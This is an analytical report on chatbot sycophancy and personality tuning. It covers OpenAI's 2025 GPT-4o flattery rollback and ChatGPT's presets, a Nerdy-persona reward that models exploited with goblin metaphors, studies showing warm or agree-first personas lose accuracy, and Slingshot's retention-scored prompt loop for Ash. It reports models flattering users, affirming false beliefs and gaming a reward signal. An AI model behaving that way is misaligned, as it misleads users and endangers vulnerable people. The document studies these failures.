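OpenAI later said that the old prompt's line about the user's vibe didn't cause the flattery. The timing supports this, because the line had been in the prompt since at least late March, a month before the update. Willison had at first blamed the old wording, and Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had encouraged that reading by writing that the company "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

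The line may still have made the new model worse. A model trained towards agreement could respond more strongly than its predecessor to an instruction to match the user. In July, xAI blamed a similar instruction for some of Grok's hateful posts. OpenAI could have checked by running the new model with both prompts, but it published no such comparison.

OpenAI said that the edit was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but gave no figures for how well it worked. An instruction against flattery can make open praise less likely, but it can't remove a tendency to please that the retraining had strengthened. The new text also didn't mention some other faults, such as urging impulsive actions. Someone who announces a plan to quit a job that afternoon can get dangerous encouragement without being complimented. The instruction to avoid "ungrounded" flattery also depends on the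 model's ability to tell deserved praise from undeserved, which the retraining had probably made harder.

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, discussed system prompts on Reddit a few hours after the rollback. As VentureBeat paraphrases her, these prompts can shape tone but are too blunt to reliably make a model disagree gracefully, so OpenAI was relying more on training for that.

A prompt extracted on May 6, about a week after the rollback, still contained the stopgap wording, according to *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025). Users therefore had the older weights with the new prompt, and any improvement they noticed that week could have come from either.

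### What the rollback restored

The rollback was probably a step backwards by the measures that had favoured HH, since it withdrew the version that brought more people back. OpenAI acted on complaints and internal signals instead. Jang said some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-rich personality, so the average user may have preferred HH, as the A/B test indicated, even if it caused the harm described in the complaints.

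The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to restore an older version because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG became the default again, and OpenAI didn't replace GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 until August.

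The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. A collection of cases can't show how often the chatbot caused or worsened a crisis. HH was in general use for only a few days, so other versions were probably involved in most of these cases.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, argued at the time that the real news was how bad GPT-4o was at being a sycophant. He warned that more skilful flattery would be harder to detect. GG's history supports him to some extent. Users forced HH out within days because its praise was ridiculous, but a milder version of the same fault lasted for months.

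### New launch checks and later releases

OpenAI promised in its May 2 post to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. If it keeps that promise, testers' doubts could stop a launch, whereas in April they were one opinion among several. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

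OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3 update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI found that the update reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%, by its own standard for a good response. Its November safety report on GPT-5.1 included new tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion or mania, though Willison complained that the report gave very little detail about its benchmarks.

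Outside testers also found progress. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The evidence on ordinary flattery is thinner. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users thought GPT-5 was as bad as ever, but the magazine's own five tests suggested otherwise.

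None of this shows whether a bad result on the new tests would stop a launch, because the public rarely hears about the versions OpenAI holds back. At least one faulty version, the o4-mini update that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025, still reached users.

OpenAI still faced the commercial pressure behind its April decision. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. By then OpenAI was also offering personality presets, so users did not all have to accept one default.

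When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, it said that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Sycophancy remained a problem for OpenAI. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that the company was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

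## ChatGPT's personality presets and tone settings

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it also gave ChatGPT users a menu of personalities. Before that, people who disliked the default manner mostly had to write their own instructions. The menu meant that one default no longer had to suit everyone, as it had during the flattery episode in April.

### Changes to the menu and the default

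OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list four presets at launch: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Listener was warm and laid-back, while Robot gave direct answers "without extra words". Users who chose none of them got Default, which OpenAI called "clear, neutral, and adaptable".

Users still complained about the default personality, despite the personality menu. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* recounts that they found GPT-5 less conversational and friendly than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. On August 12, OpenAI put GPT-4o back on the model menu for all paying users. Three days later it announced a warmer default personality for GPT-5, because users had found the first version "too reserved and professional". ChatGPT would add small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or "Great start".

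OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy after it made GPT-5 warmer. Testing for sycophancy was an improvement on April, when the launch checks hadn't covered it. But the company gave no scores, and it defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". That definition leaves out agreeing with a false belief in a tone that feels sincere, though the tests may well cover it. OpenAI didn't say whether it had made the model warmer by editing the prompt or by retraining.

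Over the next seven months OpenAI kept adjusting both the menu and the default:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 launches with Default and four presets |
| August 15, 2025 | OpenAI makes the default warmer |
| November 7, 2025 | A change of personality now applies to all of a user's chats, including existing ones |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 arrives with a warmer default and a menu of eight styles |
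| December 19, 2025 | OpenAI adds controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji |
| January 22, 2026 | A "Personality System Prompt Update" makes GPT-5.2 Instant's default more conversational |
| February 10, 2026 | Another update makes GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone" |
| March 17, 2026 | OpenAI retires the Nerdy preset and moves its users to Default |

In November, OpenAI renamed Listener as Friendly and Robot as Efficient, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. Cynic and Nerd became Cynical and Nerdy, but otherwise stayed the same. The December controls each offer "more", "less" or the default. A reviewer who used them for a weekend reported in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* that changing a setting affected the replies instantly.

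OpenAI also kept changing the default tone. After GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, nearly the opposite of their complaint in August. The January update then made the next model more conversational, and 19 days later, in February, OpenAI made it more measured. Those two aims don't strictly conflict, but the sequence suggests that the company was still searching for the right tone. The January update is the only change to the default in the table that OpenAI labelled as a prompt edit. The February update also applied to the API, which suggests that OpenAI had changed the model itself.

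By September 2026, the personality menu consisted of Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users could also adjust four controls with three positions each, which makes 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, not counting custom instructions. A company could hardly test all of them as thoroughly as it tests a new model. The controls were still available in October, when Komando (2026) wrote in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that most people had never opened them. If that's right, the default still determines how ChatGPT sounds to most of its users.

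### How a preset works

OpenAI rarely publishes the text that a preset adds to the model's instructions, but its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes much of the text for Nerdy. The text begins by describing the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" and later instructs it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Users could choose Nerdy from the menu without writing these instructions or knowing that they existed.

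ChatGPT's model receives a user's message together with the text of the preset the user has chosen. OpenAI's help page gives sample replies to the message "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" Efficient replies, "You are assuming intent from silence." Friendly begins, "Probably. But that's not a moral failing".

The preset doesn't apply equally to everything ChatGPT writes. If a user with Friendly selected asks for a program to calculate shipping costs, the program should look the same as under any other preset. ChatGPT is also supposed to write emails and résumés to match the request, not the preset.

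The December controls seem to work the same way, with shorter instructions. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, turning warmth up instructs the model to "sound more sincere and kind", and turning it down instructs the model to use a more emotionally neutral tone. Only the description of less warmth includes the condition that answers stay as long and complete as before.

The page gives sample answers to a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. The neutral sample includes researching the company and confirming the logistics in advance. The warm one starts with "You've got this" and leaves out both. These are brief illustrations, so they are weak evidence about real replies.

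OpenAI's sample answers don't perfectly fit its position that a personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates. When asked whether someone could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, Default answers "Technically… maybe", Efficient answers "Possible but limited", and Candid answers "not really". A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the presets may not have caused the difference. Separating a preset's effect from this random variation takes many questions and repeated runs, as in the experiments on warmth described below.

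### The user, the default and the data

Users can pick a style for ChatGPT, and OpenAI sets the default for everyone who doesn't. OpenAI can also study which styles users pick and use that to decide what to offer next. Each of these three choices could drive a selection loop, but the public evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The user's own choice of style is fully documented. It also gives the fastest feedback of any case so far, because the user can change the style, read one reply and change it back. The only standard is the user's taste, and the change affects only that user's conversations.

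OpenAI's control of the default is also documented, with dates, but its reasons are vague. In the release notes, OpenAI attributes the August change to "user feedback" without citing a number of complaints or a rating. When GPT-5.1 came out, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*. This is a good argument for offering a menu, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI chooses the default.

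The evidence that OpenAI learns from users' choices is partial. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the November presets as designed to fit "what we've learned about how people naturally steer the model". So OpenAI had studied how people ask for a tone, but it didn't describe its data or method. ChatGPT also became able to detect when a user asks for a particular style and offer to save it as a setting. The saved style then applies to later conversations, and it presumably gives OpenAI a clearer record of what people want.

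OpenAI has described how data from users led it to change default settings other than personality. In January 2026 it lowered the default thinking time of one of its models after observing that "users prefer faster responses", and it made another small reduction in February based on testing. In September 2026 it changed the default permission for new connections to health data because more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use that data without asking each time. OpenAI probably considers the same kind of data on tone, but no public document connects the popularity of a preset to a change in the default personality.

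The January change to thinking time accidentally reduced the Extended setting as well, and OpenAI restored it 25 days later. Until then, users who had deliberately asked for more thinking got less of it, which shows that a company can change what a setting does while keeping its label.

It is also hard to tell how a preset affects users when they choose it themselves. If people who use Friendly come back more often than people who use Efficient, Friendly may be bringing them back, or people who want company may choose Friendly while people with one technical question choose Efficient. To find out whether a friendlier default would raise retention, OpenAI would need to run an A/B test that assigns it at random to people who hadn't asked for it.

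### How the Nerdy preset affected later models

The Nerdy case shows that a persona can persist after its prompt is removed. OpenAI's account of the case is unusually detailed, but the company is reporting on its own product.

OpenAI wrote a prompt for the Nerdy personality and also trained its models to play the part, using reinforcement learning with a reward signal that scored how well replies suited the personality. The signal unintentionally gave especially high scores to metaphors involving creatures. The passages of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention such metaphors.

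The first signs appeared in November 2025. While OpenAI was investigating complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar manner, a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for them too. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still uncommon enough that nobody was alarmed.

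After GPT-5.4 launched in March 2026, users and staff noticed a larger increase. OpenAI then sorted the replies by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". From those two figures, the rate of mentions per response under Nerdy, relative to the rate in all other responses, was

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78.$$

A gap that large rules out a general fashion for the word as the explanation. It doesn't quite prove that the preset was responsible, because people who like fantasy games may be more likely both to choose a personality called Nerdy and to ask about goblins.

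OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that models had produced during reinforcement learning. It compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Since the tasks were the same, users' interests couldn't explain the difference.

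The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which creature words did better, not how much better they did. OpenAI didn't publish the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. With 21 datasets, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance a little under 3% of the time if creature words made no difference to the reward. That would be modest evidence on its own, especially as OpenAI examined several reward signals and reported the one that stood out. It is much more convincing alongside the finding that goblins were concentrated under the same personality.

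The reward explains why Nerdy replies mentioned goblins so often, but other replies mentioned them too. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it, starting from a much lower level.

This is possible because every personality uses the same weights. Training that makes a word more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others, and nothing in reinforcement learning guarantees that a habit will stay where the company rewarded it. OpenAI describes how the habit could then grow:

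1. The training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the replies it generates during training.
4. OpenAI includes some of those replies in the examples it uses for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them.
5. The model becomes more likely to use the word in general.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as an unusual number that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

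OpenAI retired Nerdy on March 17, saying it wanted "to simplify options and improve response quality", and gave a fuller explanation six weeks later. After the preset was removed, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy preset.

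OpenAI has not published a direct test, which would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the Nerdy reward and one without it. Something else in the training could therefore have encouraged mentions of goblins under every prompt at once, and the company says only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from Nerdy. Still, the reward favoured the words, their use also rose in replies that never received the reward, and the fine-tuning data gave the habit a way to spread. A separate cause that produced the same pattern seems less likely.

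Deleting a prompt undoes its effects on a given set of weights, but this case shows that some of the persona remains when a company trains its next model on replies the prompt helped produce. There is no evidence that users caused this by choosing Nerdy. OpenAI decided to offer the personality and train for it. Although the preset accounted for only one reply in forty, it changed how ChatGPT wrote for everyone else.

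OpenAI sometimes uses a system prompt to test behaviour that it plans to train into its models later. When it launched study mode in July 2025, which makes ChatGPT guide students with questions instead of just giving answers, OpenAI said that the feature ran on "custom system instructions" and could behave inconsistently. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked from "iteration and user feedback". The Nerdy case suggests that such training may also give a model habits that nobody chose.

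OpenAI dealt with GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins by adding a line to the instructions for Codex, where employees had noticed it. The model had already learned the habit, so this was a stopgap, like xAI's patch for Grok 4. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the line, for anyone who wanted the goblin mentions back.

A line in the prompt works well against a habit like this because the habit is easy to name. It is also easy to count, which is how OpenAI traced it. Searching for a word would not reveal that a persona had made the model slightly more willing to agree with mistaken users.

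### What warmth does to accuracy

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.1 included an example of a warmer tone. A user who has spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that "most people probably didn't think that", and recommends a stain-removing pen. GPT-5.1 Thinking answers "no, they didn't", and adds that the others "probably respected that you powered through". The second answer is kinder, but it is also more certain about what the others thought, which the model has no way to verify.

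To test whether this happens in general, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama. For the training data, they rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations with people to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then tested the fine-tuned models with questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

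The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge, with an average increase of 7.4 points. This was a large change, since the original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average.

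The damage was greatest when users seemed vulnerable. The researchers added personal remarks to some of the questions, and the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness but shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the researchers added false beliefs, such as a user suggesting that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

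Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities, but the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on one test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were somewhat shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

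The most useful check was to train two of the models to be cold, using the same conversations and settings. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So the loss of accuracy came from the warmth, not from fine-tuning itself. The warm models had apparently learned more than a friendly manner from the rewritten replies, perhaps including a human habit of softening the truth to keep someone happy.

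These results apply most directly to companies that retrain a model to be warmer. Turning up ChatGPT's warmth setting adds an instruction instead, and the evidence that this reduces accuracy is weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues gave two of the original models, Llama-70B and Qwen-32B, a system prompt with the same request for warmth. Accuracy fell by less than it did after retraining, and the effect varied between models and tasks. Errors increased most when the user stated a false belief, by 12 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen.

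The effect of a warm prompt seems to depend heavily on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 small and medium-sized open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with personas that varied in agreeableness. In some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, agreeable personas were much more sycophantic. In others, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, personality made far less difference. For some models, an explicit persona even reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt. A company therefore can't assume that a preset that was harmless with its last model will be harmless with the next one. The paper recommends adding a guardrail to agreeable personas, such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy".

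A prompt can do much more damage if it includes an explicit instruction to agree with the user. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four personas for GPT-5.4-mini with system prompts alone. The "objective" persona was instructed to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" persona was supportive and criticised gently. The "hard-sycophantic" persona put agreement ahead of factual accuracy. The baseline had no persona instructions.

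In one test, the model answered a question and then faced repeated pressure to accept a different answer. With the same weights, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective persona, 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic persona. The hard-sycophantic persona was instructed to agree, so its score doesn't show how much warmth reduces accuracy. The objective persona's score is more relevant to ordinary products because it suggests that a few sentences can make a chatbot considerably harder to persuade to abandon a correct answer.

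Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned people to the four personas. In one study, 200 participants discussed topics such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 participants got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, even though its prompt included an instruction to remain respectful. They also trusted it less than the baseline. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly better than the baseline.

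The most accurate of these prompts would probably lose an A/B test on satisfaction, so a company that selects prompts by user ratings might reject it unless the company also set a minimum standard for accuracy. Making the chatbot more flattering did not clearly increase approval. Selecting by ratings may therefore mainly discourage candour, at least with a default that already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. But each study had only about 50 people per persona, so the researchers could easily have missed a small benefit from flattery.

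Participants changed their opinions about as often with every persona, and their final emails were of similar quality, so the more accurate persona had no visible benefit on these tasks. This isn't very surprising, because the discussion topics had no correct answer and a polite complaint about headphones doesn't require much criticism. The results might differ for someone with a dangerous plan or a false belief about a medicine.

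Presets could help. The participants hadn't asked for an objective assistant, whereas a ChatGPT user who picks Candid has asked for bluntness and may mind it less. A menu can also keep a style available that most users would reject. But it helps only those who open it, and the people who most need to hear that they are wrong may not open it.

None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's own settings. The settings may do better than the research prompts, because OpenAI has trained its models to follow them and may have included safeguards. They may also do worse, since that same training led ChatGPT to bring up goblins. A tester could easily check by asking the same few hundred questions with warmth set to "more" and to "less", including some from users who are sad and mistaken. OpenAI's announcements and help pages for the settings include no such results.

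## Ash, a mental-health chatbot tuned on next-day retention

Ash is a chatbot for emotional support made by Slingshot AI, a New York startup. According to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025), it launched in July 2025 after a trial with 50,000 users, and investors had by then put $93 million into the company. Slingshot trained Ash's model on transcripts of therapy and similar conversations. A system prompt gives the model its conversational strategies and safety rules, and Slingshot has built software that rewrites this prompt and tests the new versions on users. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports eight cycles of this process, including the rule for choosing the winning version and the uncertainty of each result, in more detail than anything public about Grok or ChatGPT.

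### Automatic prompt optimisation

Automatic prompt optimisation uses software to search for better prompts. A language model usually proposes new wordings, and a program scores them on a set of tasks and keeps the ones that do well. Some methods ask the model for variations on the best prompt so far. Evolutionary methods combine two successful prompts into a new one. Others have the model criticise a prompt's mistakes and then revise it, which researchers have likened to following a gradient, the direction in which a mathematical function rises fastest. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Melcer and others that these criticisms don't behave like gradients, and that the gains come from trying many prompts and checking which ones work.

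Checking is difficult because scores are noisy. *POLCA*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, explains that one lucky or unlucky example can mislead a model that is optimising prompts into dropping promising ideas too early.

Slingshot's method follows a simple rule called hill climbing. Let $p_k$ be the incumbent in cycle $k$, $C_k$ the set of new candidates, and $\hat{R}(p)$ the measured score of prompt $p$. The next incumbent is

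$$p_{k+1} = \underset{p \,\in\, \{p_k\} \cup C_k}{\arg\max}\ \hat{R}(p),$$

or in words, whichever of the old and new prompts has the highest measured score. The old prompt is one of the options, so the rule never adopts a candidate that measured worse, though luck can still let a worse one through.

Zhu and colleagues compare three ways of writing candidate prompts. SAGE uses several AI agents that can run code to work out why the current prompt fails. The two simpler methods give a language model a summary of the errors and ask it for a better prompt, and one of them, the evolutionary method, also combines earlier prompts. In a test of translating financial formulas into code, the model got 67.5% right with its original prompt, 86.5% with SAGE's and 85.5% with either of the others. The simplest method scored highest at labelling financial terms, and the evolutionary method scored highest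 at carrying out tasks in everyday apps.

Zhu and colleagues attribute these rankings to the kinds of error each task produces. But the three methods' scores were always less than two points apart, on tests of 168 to 441 questions, so the rankings could easily be due to chance. Searching for a better prompt clearly helped, but the benchmarks give much less reason to prefer SAGE's elaborate search method.

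### One cycle with live users

A conversation about loneliness has no correct answer to score, so Slingshot scores Ash's prompts by next-day retention. Each cycle starts with users' conversations under the current prompt. One agent looks for patterns in them and suggests what Ash may be doing wrong. Another picks the most promising suggestions, and several more investigate one each, counting how often the pattern occurs and reading examples. They might find that Ash responds to practical complaints by looking for hidden feelings, and that users who get these responses return less often. Other agents then use the findings to write complete new prompts. One run takes about an hour and costs 66 US dollars on average, so the agents' work for all eight cycles cost roughly 530 dollars.

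Clinical experts review every candidate prompt before any user sees it. They can reject candidates, but they didn't rewrite any during the eight cycles. One to three candidates pass each review. Slingshot A/B tests them against the current prompt for about 48 hours, and assigns users afresh in the next cycle.

Slingshot first excludes any candidate that does worse on automated checks for safety violations or sycophancy. The best remaining candidate replaces the incumbent if it has higher retention. A fixed rule therefore determines the final choice, whereas people made it at xAI and OpenAI. The test takes about 46 times as long as the agents' work, so faster or cheaper AI would hardly speed up the loop.

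### Eight cycles of small gains

The gains in the table are relative, so a 10% gain would take retention from 30% to 33%. The chance of beating the incumbent is the probability that the new prompt's true retention was higher, based on that cycle's data alone. The last column corrects for the winner's curse, the tendency of winning results to look better than they are.

| Cycle | Promoted change | Measured gain | Chance of beating the incumbent | Corrected gain |
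|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial SAGE prompt | 5.91% | 88% | 1.63% |
| 2 | First-session depth pacing | 2.45% | 82% | 1.48% |
| 3 | None (incumbent kept) | – | – | 0% |
| 4 | Depth pacing and jargon ban | 1.52% | 63% | 1.10% |
| 5 | Honest over agreeable | 5.12% | 98% | 2.56% |
| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | 1.77% | 77% | 1.30% |
| 7 | Vary moves across turns | 3.09% | 92% | 1.91% |
| 8 | Active identity construction | 6.53% | 98% | 2.53% |

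Only cycles 5 and 8 passed Slingshot's 95% significance threshold. The standard error averaged about 3%, compared with 1.7% in the earlier example with 10,000 users per version, so most of these tests were too small to detect a gain of a few per cent.

Slingshot promoted a candidate in seven of eight cycles, but about five or six cycles would have produced an apparent winner even if no candidate had any effect. It tested 19 candidates in all, so it was usually picking the best of two or three.

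Compounding the seven measured gains gives a total of 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues report this figure but reject it as inflated, because they used the same measurement to pick each winner and to estimate its effect.

### Correcting for the winner's curse

Their correction, called shrinkage, pulls each measurement towards the average of all the candidates. Suppose a candidate has a true effect $\theta$, and a test measures it as $y$ with standard error $s$. Suppose also that the true effects of all such candidates vary around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If both the errors and the true effects follow the normal bell curve, the probability of a given $\theta$ after the test is proportional to

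$$\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\theta)^2}{2s^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The first factor favours values close to the measurement, and the second favours values close to the average. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the most probable value, where the two pulls balance:

$$\frac{y-\theta}{s^2} = \frac{\theta-\mu}{\tau^2}.$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected estimate:

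$$\hat{\theta} = \mu + b\,(y-\mu), \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

The shrinkage factor $b$ lies between 0 and 1. A precise test has a small $s$ and a $b$ near 1, so its adjusted estimate stays close to the measured gain, while the estimate for a noisy test ends up close to the average.

From the 19 candidates, Zhu and colleagues estimated an average effect of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%. Cycle 8 measured a gain of 6.53% with a standard error of 3.07%, so

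$$b = \frac{1.88^2}{1.88^2+3.07^2} \approx 0.27, \qquad \hat{\theta} \approx 1.02 + 0.27 \times (6.53-1.02) \approx 2.5.$$

With unrounded inputs, the result is 2.53%. Cycle 1's measured gain was almost as large, but its standard error was 5%, so its corrected gain is 1.63%.

The formula removes the selection bias even though it has no term for selection. The estimate already accounts for a candidate's score, and the others' lower scores give no further information about that candidate's true effect. This holds only if the assumed average and spread are right.

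Multiplying the corrected gains gives a combined gain of 13.2% (95% interval 4.4% to 22.7%). When Zhu and colleagues instead estimated the bias by simulating the selection process, they got a combined gain of 11.1%. Ash's overall next-day retention rose by 13.7% in the same period, but they don't count this as confirmation because the app was changing in other ways and there was no control group.

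The interval is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the average effect of 1.02% were known, although 19 noisy tests can't measure it well. The standard error of that average is roughly 0.8 points, so the true average could be zero. With an average of zero, the same formula gives a total gain of about 7.6%, with an interval from just below zero to about 17%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some uncertainty but describe the understatement as mild. The loop probably raised retention, but the estimated size of the gain depends heavily on the average effect assumed for prompts in general.

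Slingshot could have gotten a more direct answer from a permanent control group, by keeping a small random share of users on the original prompt and comparing them with everyone else after eight cycles. Its policy forbids leaving users on a prompt when it has a "strong conviction" that the prompt is worse. That policy is reasonable, but the evidence from most individual cycles didn't justify much conviction. In cycle 4, the odds that the new prompt was better were less than two to one.

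Without that group, the total depends on the gains multiplying. They may not if two edits fix the same problem, or if an edit works partly because it is new. Zhu and colleagues also warn that users change over time along with the prompt, so gains may shrink. They leave open whether such a loop would eventually settle or go back and forth.

### The brevity prompt that Slingshot barred

The fourth cycle had three candidates. One, "Conversational brevity", had passed clinical review, and its effect on retention was acceptable. But the automated check flagged 13.78% of its messages as sycophantic, against 2.72% for the incumbent in the same period, and this ruled it out. The rates for the other two candidates were 2.16% and 2.41%, and the one at 2.41% won. Zhu and colleagues don't give the brevity prompt's retention figure, so it is unclear whether that prompt would have won without the check.

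They also don't explain why brevity made Ash more sycophantic. Perhaps a short reply keeps the sympathy and leaves out the disagreement, as the cooking assistant's compliment crowded out its advice. An instruction to be brief looks harmless, so it isn't surprising that the reviewers let it through. Checking only for dangerous replies wouldn't have caught the sycophancy either, because safety violations fell from 0.018% of messages with the incumbent to 0.010%.

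This gate did what OpenAI's launch checks failed to do in April 2025. Slingshot needs one because flattery can raise retention. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), a report on companion chatbots, warns that sycophancy can increase both trust and engagement. It doesn't always do so, though, and cycle 5's "Honest over agreeable" prompt had one of the two clearest gains in the table. Naveed and Fain's participants, by contrast, were less satisfied with a more candid persona. People who come to Ash with a personal problem may value honesty more than people who want feedback on an email, or Slingshot's agents may have found a kinder way to word it.

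The gate apparently scores messages from the live test, so some users would have had the flattering version for up to two days. Slingshot also monitors tests in real time and automatically rolls back a prompt if Ash handles crises worse. The gate is much worse at detecting rare failures than common ones. At a rate of 0.018%, reliably detecting a doubling of safety violations would take about 130,000 messages per version, even if every message were independent. Sycophancy is common enough to measure in two days, but Slingshot has to rely mainly on clinical review and crisis monitoring to catch a small rise in dangerous replies.

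### Instructions to probe less

Zhu and colleagues print several instructions from the prompt as it stood after eight cycles. Most tell Ash to hold back. Ash should let the user decide how emotional a conversation becomes, however many sessions they have had. It should not suggest that the user's problem is really about something deeper, and the prompt lists phrases to avoid, such as "Part of you knows" and "Underneath that". If someone is frustrated because their dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should talk about the dog, not about feeling out of control in life. When a user doesn't want to discuss something, Ash should acknowledge this without asking another probing question in the same message.

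Many users would probably welcome these changes. Unwanted psychoanalysis irritates users and makes them less likely to return, so in this case improving next-day retention may well also serve their interests.

Tuning for retention can also make Ash less helpful. Someone who mentions only that they can't sleep may be depressed, and a therapist might gently ask about it. The new prompt tells Ash to treat the insomnia as a practical problem and wait. If such questions make people uncomfortable, tuning for retention will favour not asking them, even when asking would have helped. Interpretation is also a recognised technique that Ash uses often. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified what Ash did in conversations with 286 users and found reflections on the user's patterns in 39% of segments.

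The loop is better at removing a bad habit than at finding a new approach. The agents learn from past conversations, so they mostly refine what Ash already does. Zhu and colleagues say that a really new direction has to come from outside the loop, such as from clinicians.

### Next-day retention as a proxy for recovery

Slingshot's researchers would rather select for symptom change, but they give three reasons for using retention. First, the app records retention automatically, whereas questionnaires are a burden and the people who keep filling them in aren't typical. Second, Ash users who engage more also improve more, which they say makes retention "an adequate proxy". Third, Ash needs enough returning users before anyone can measure its longer-term effects.

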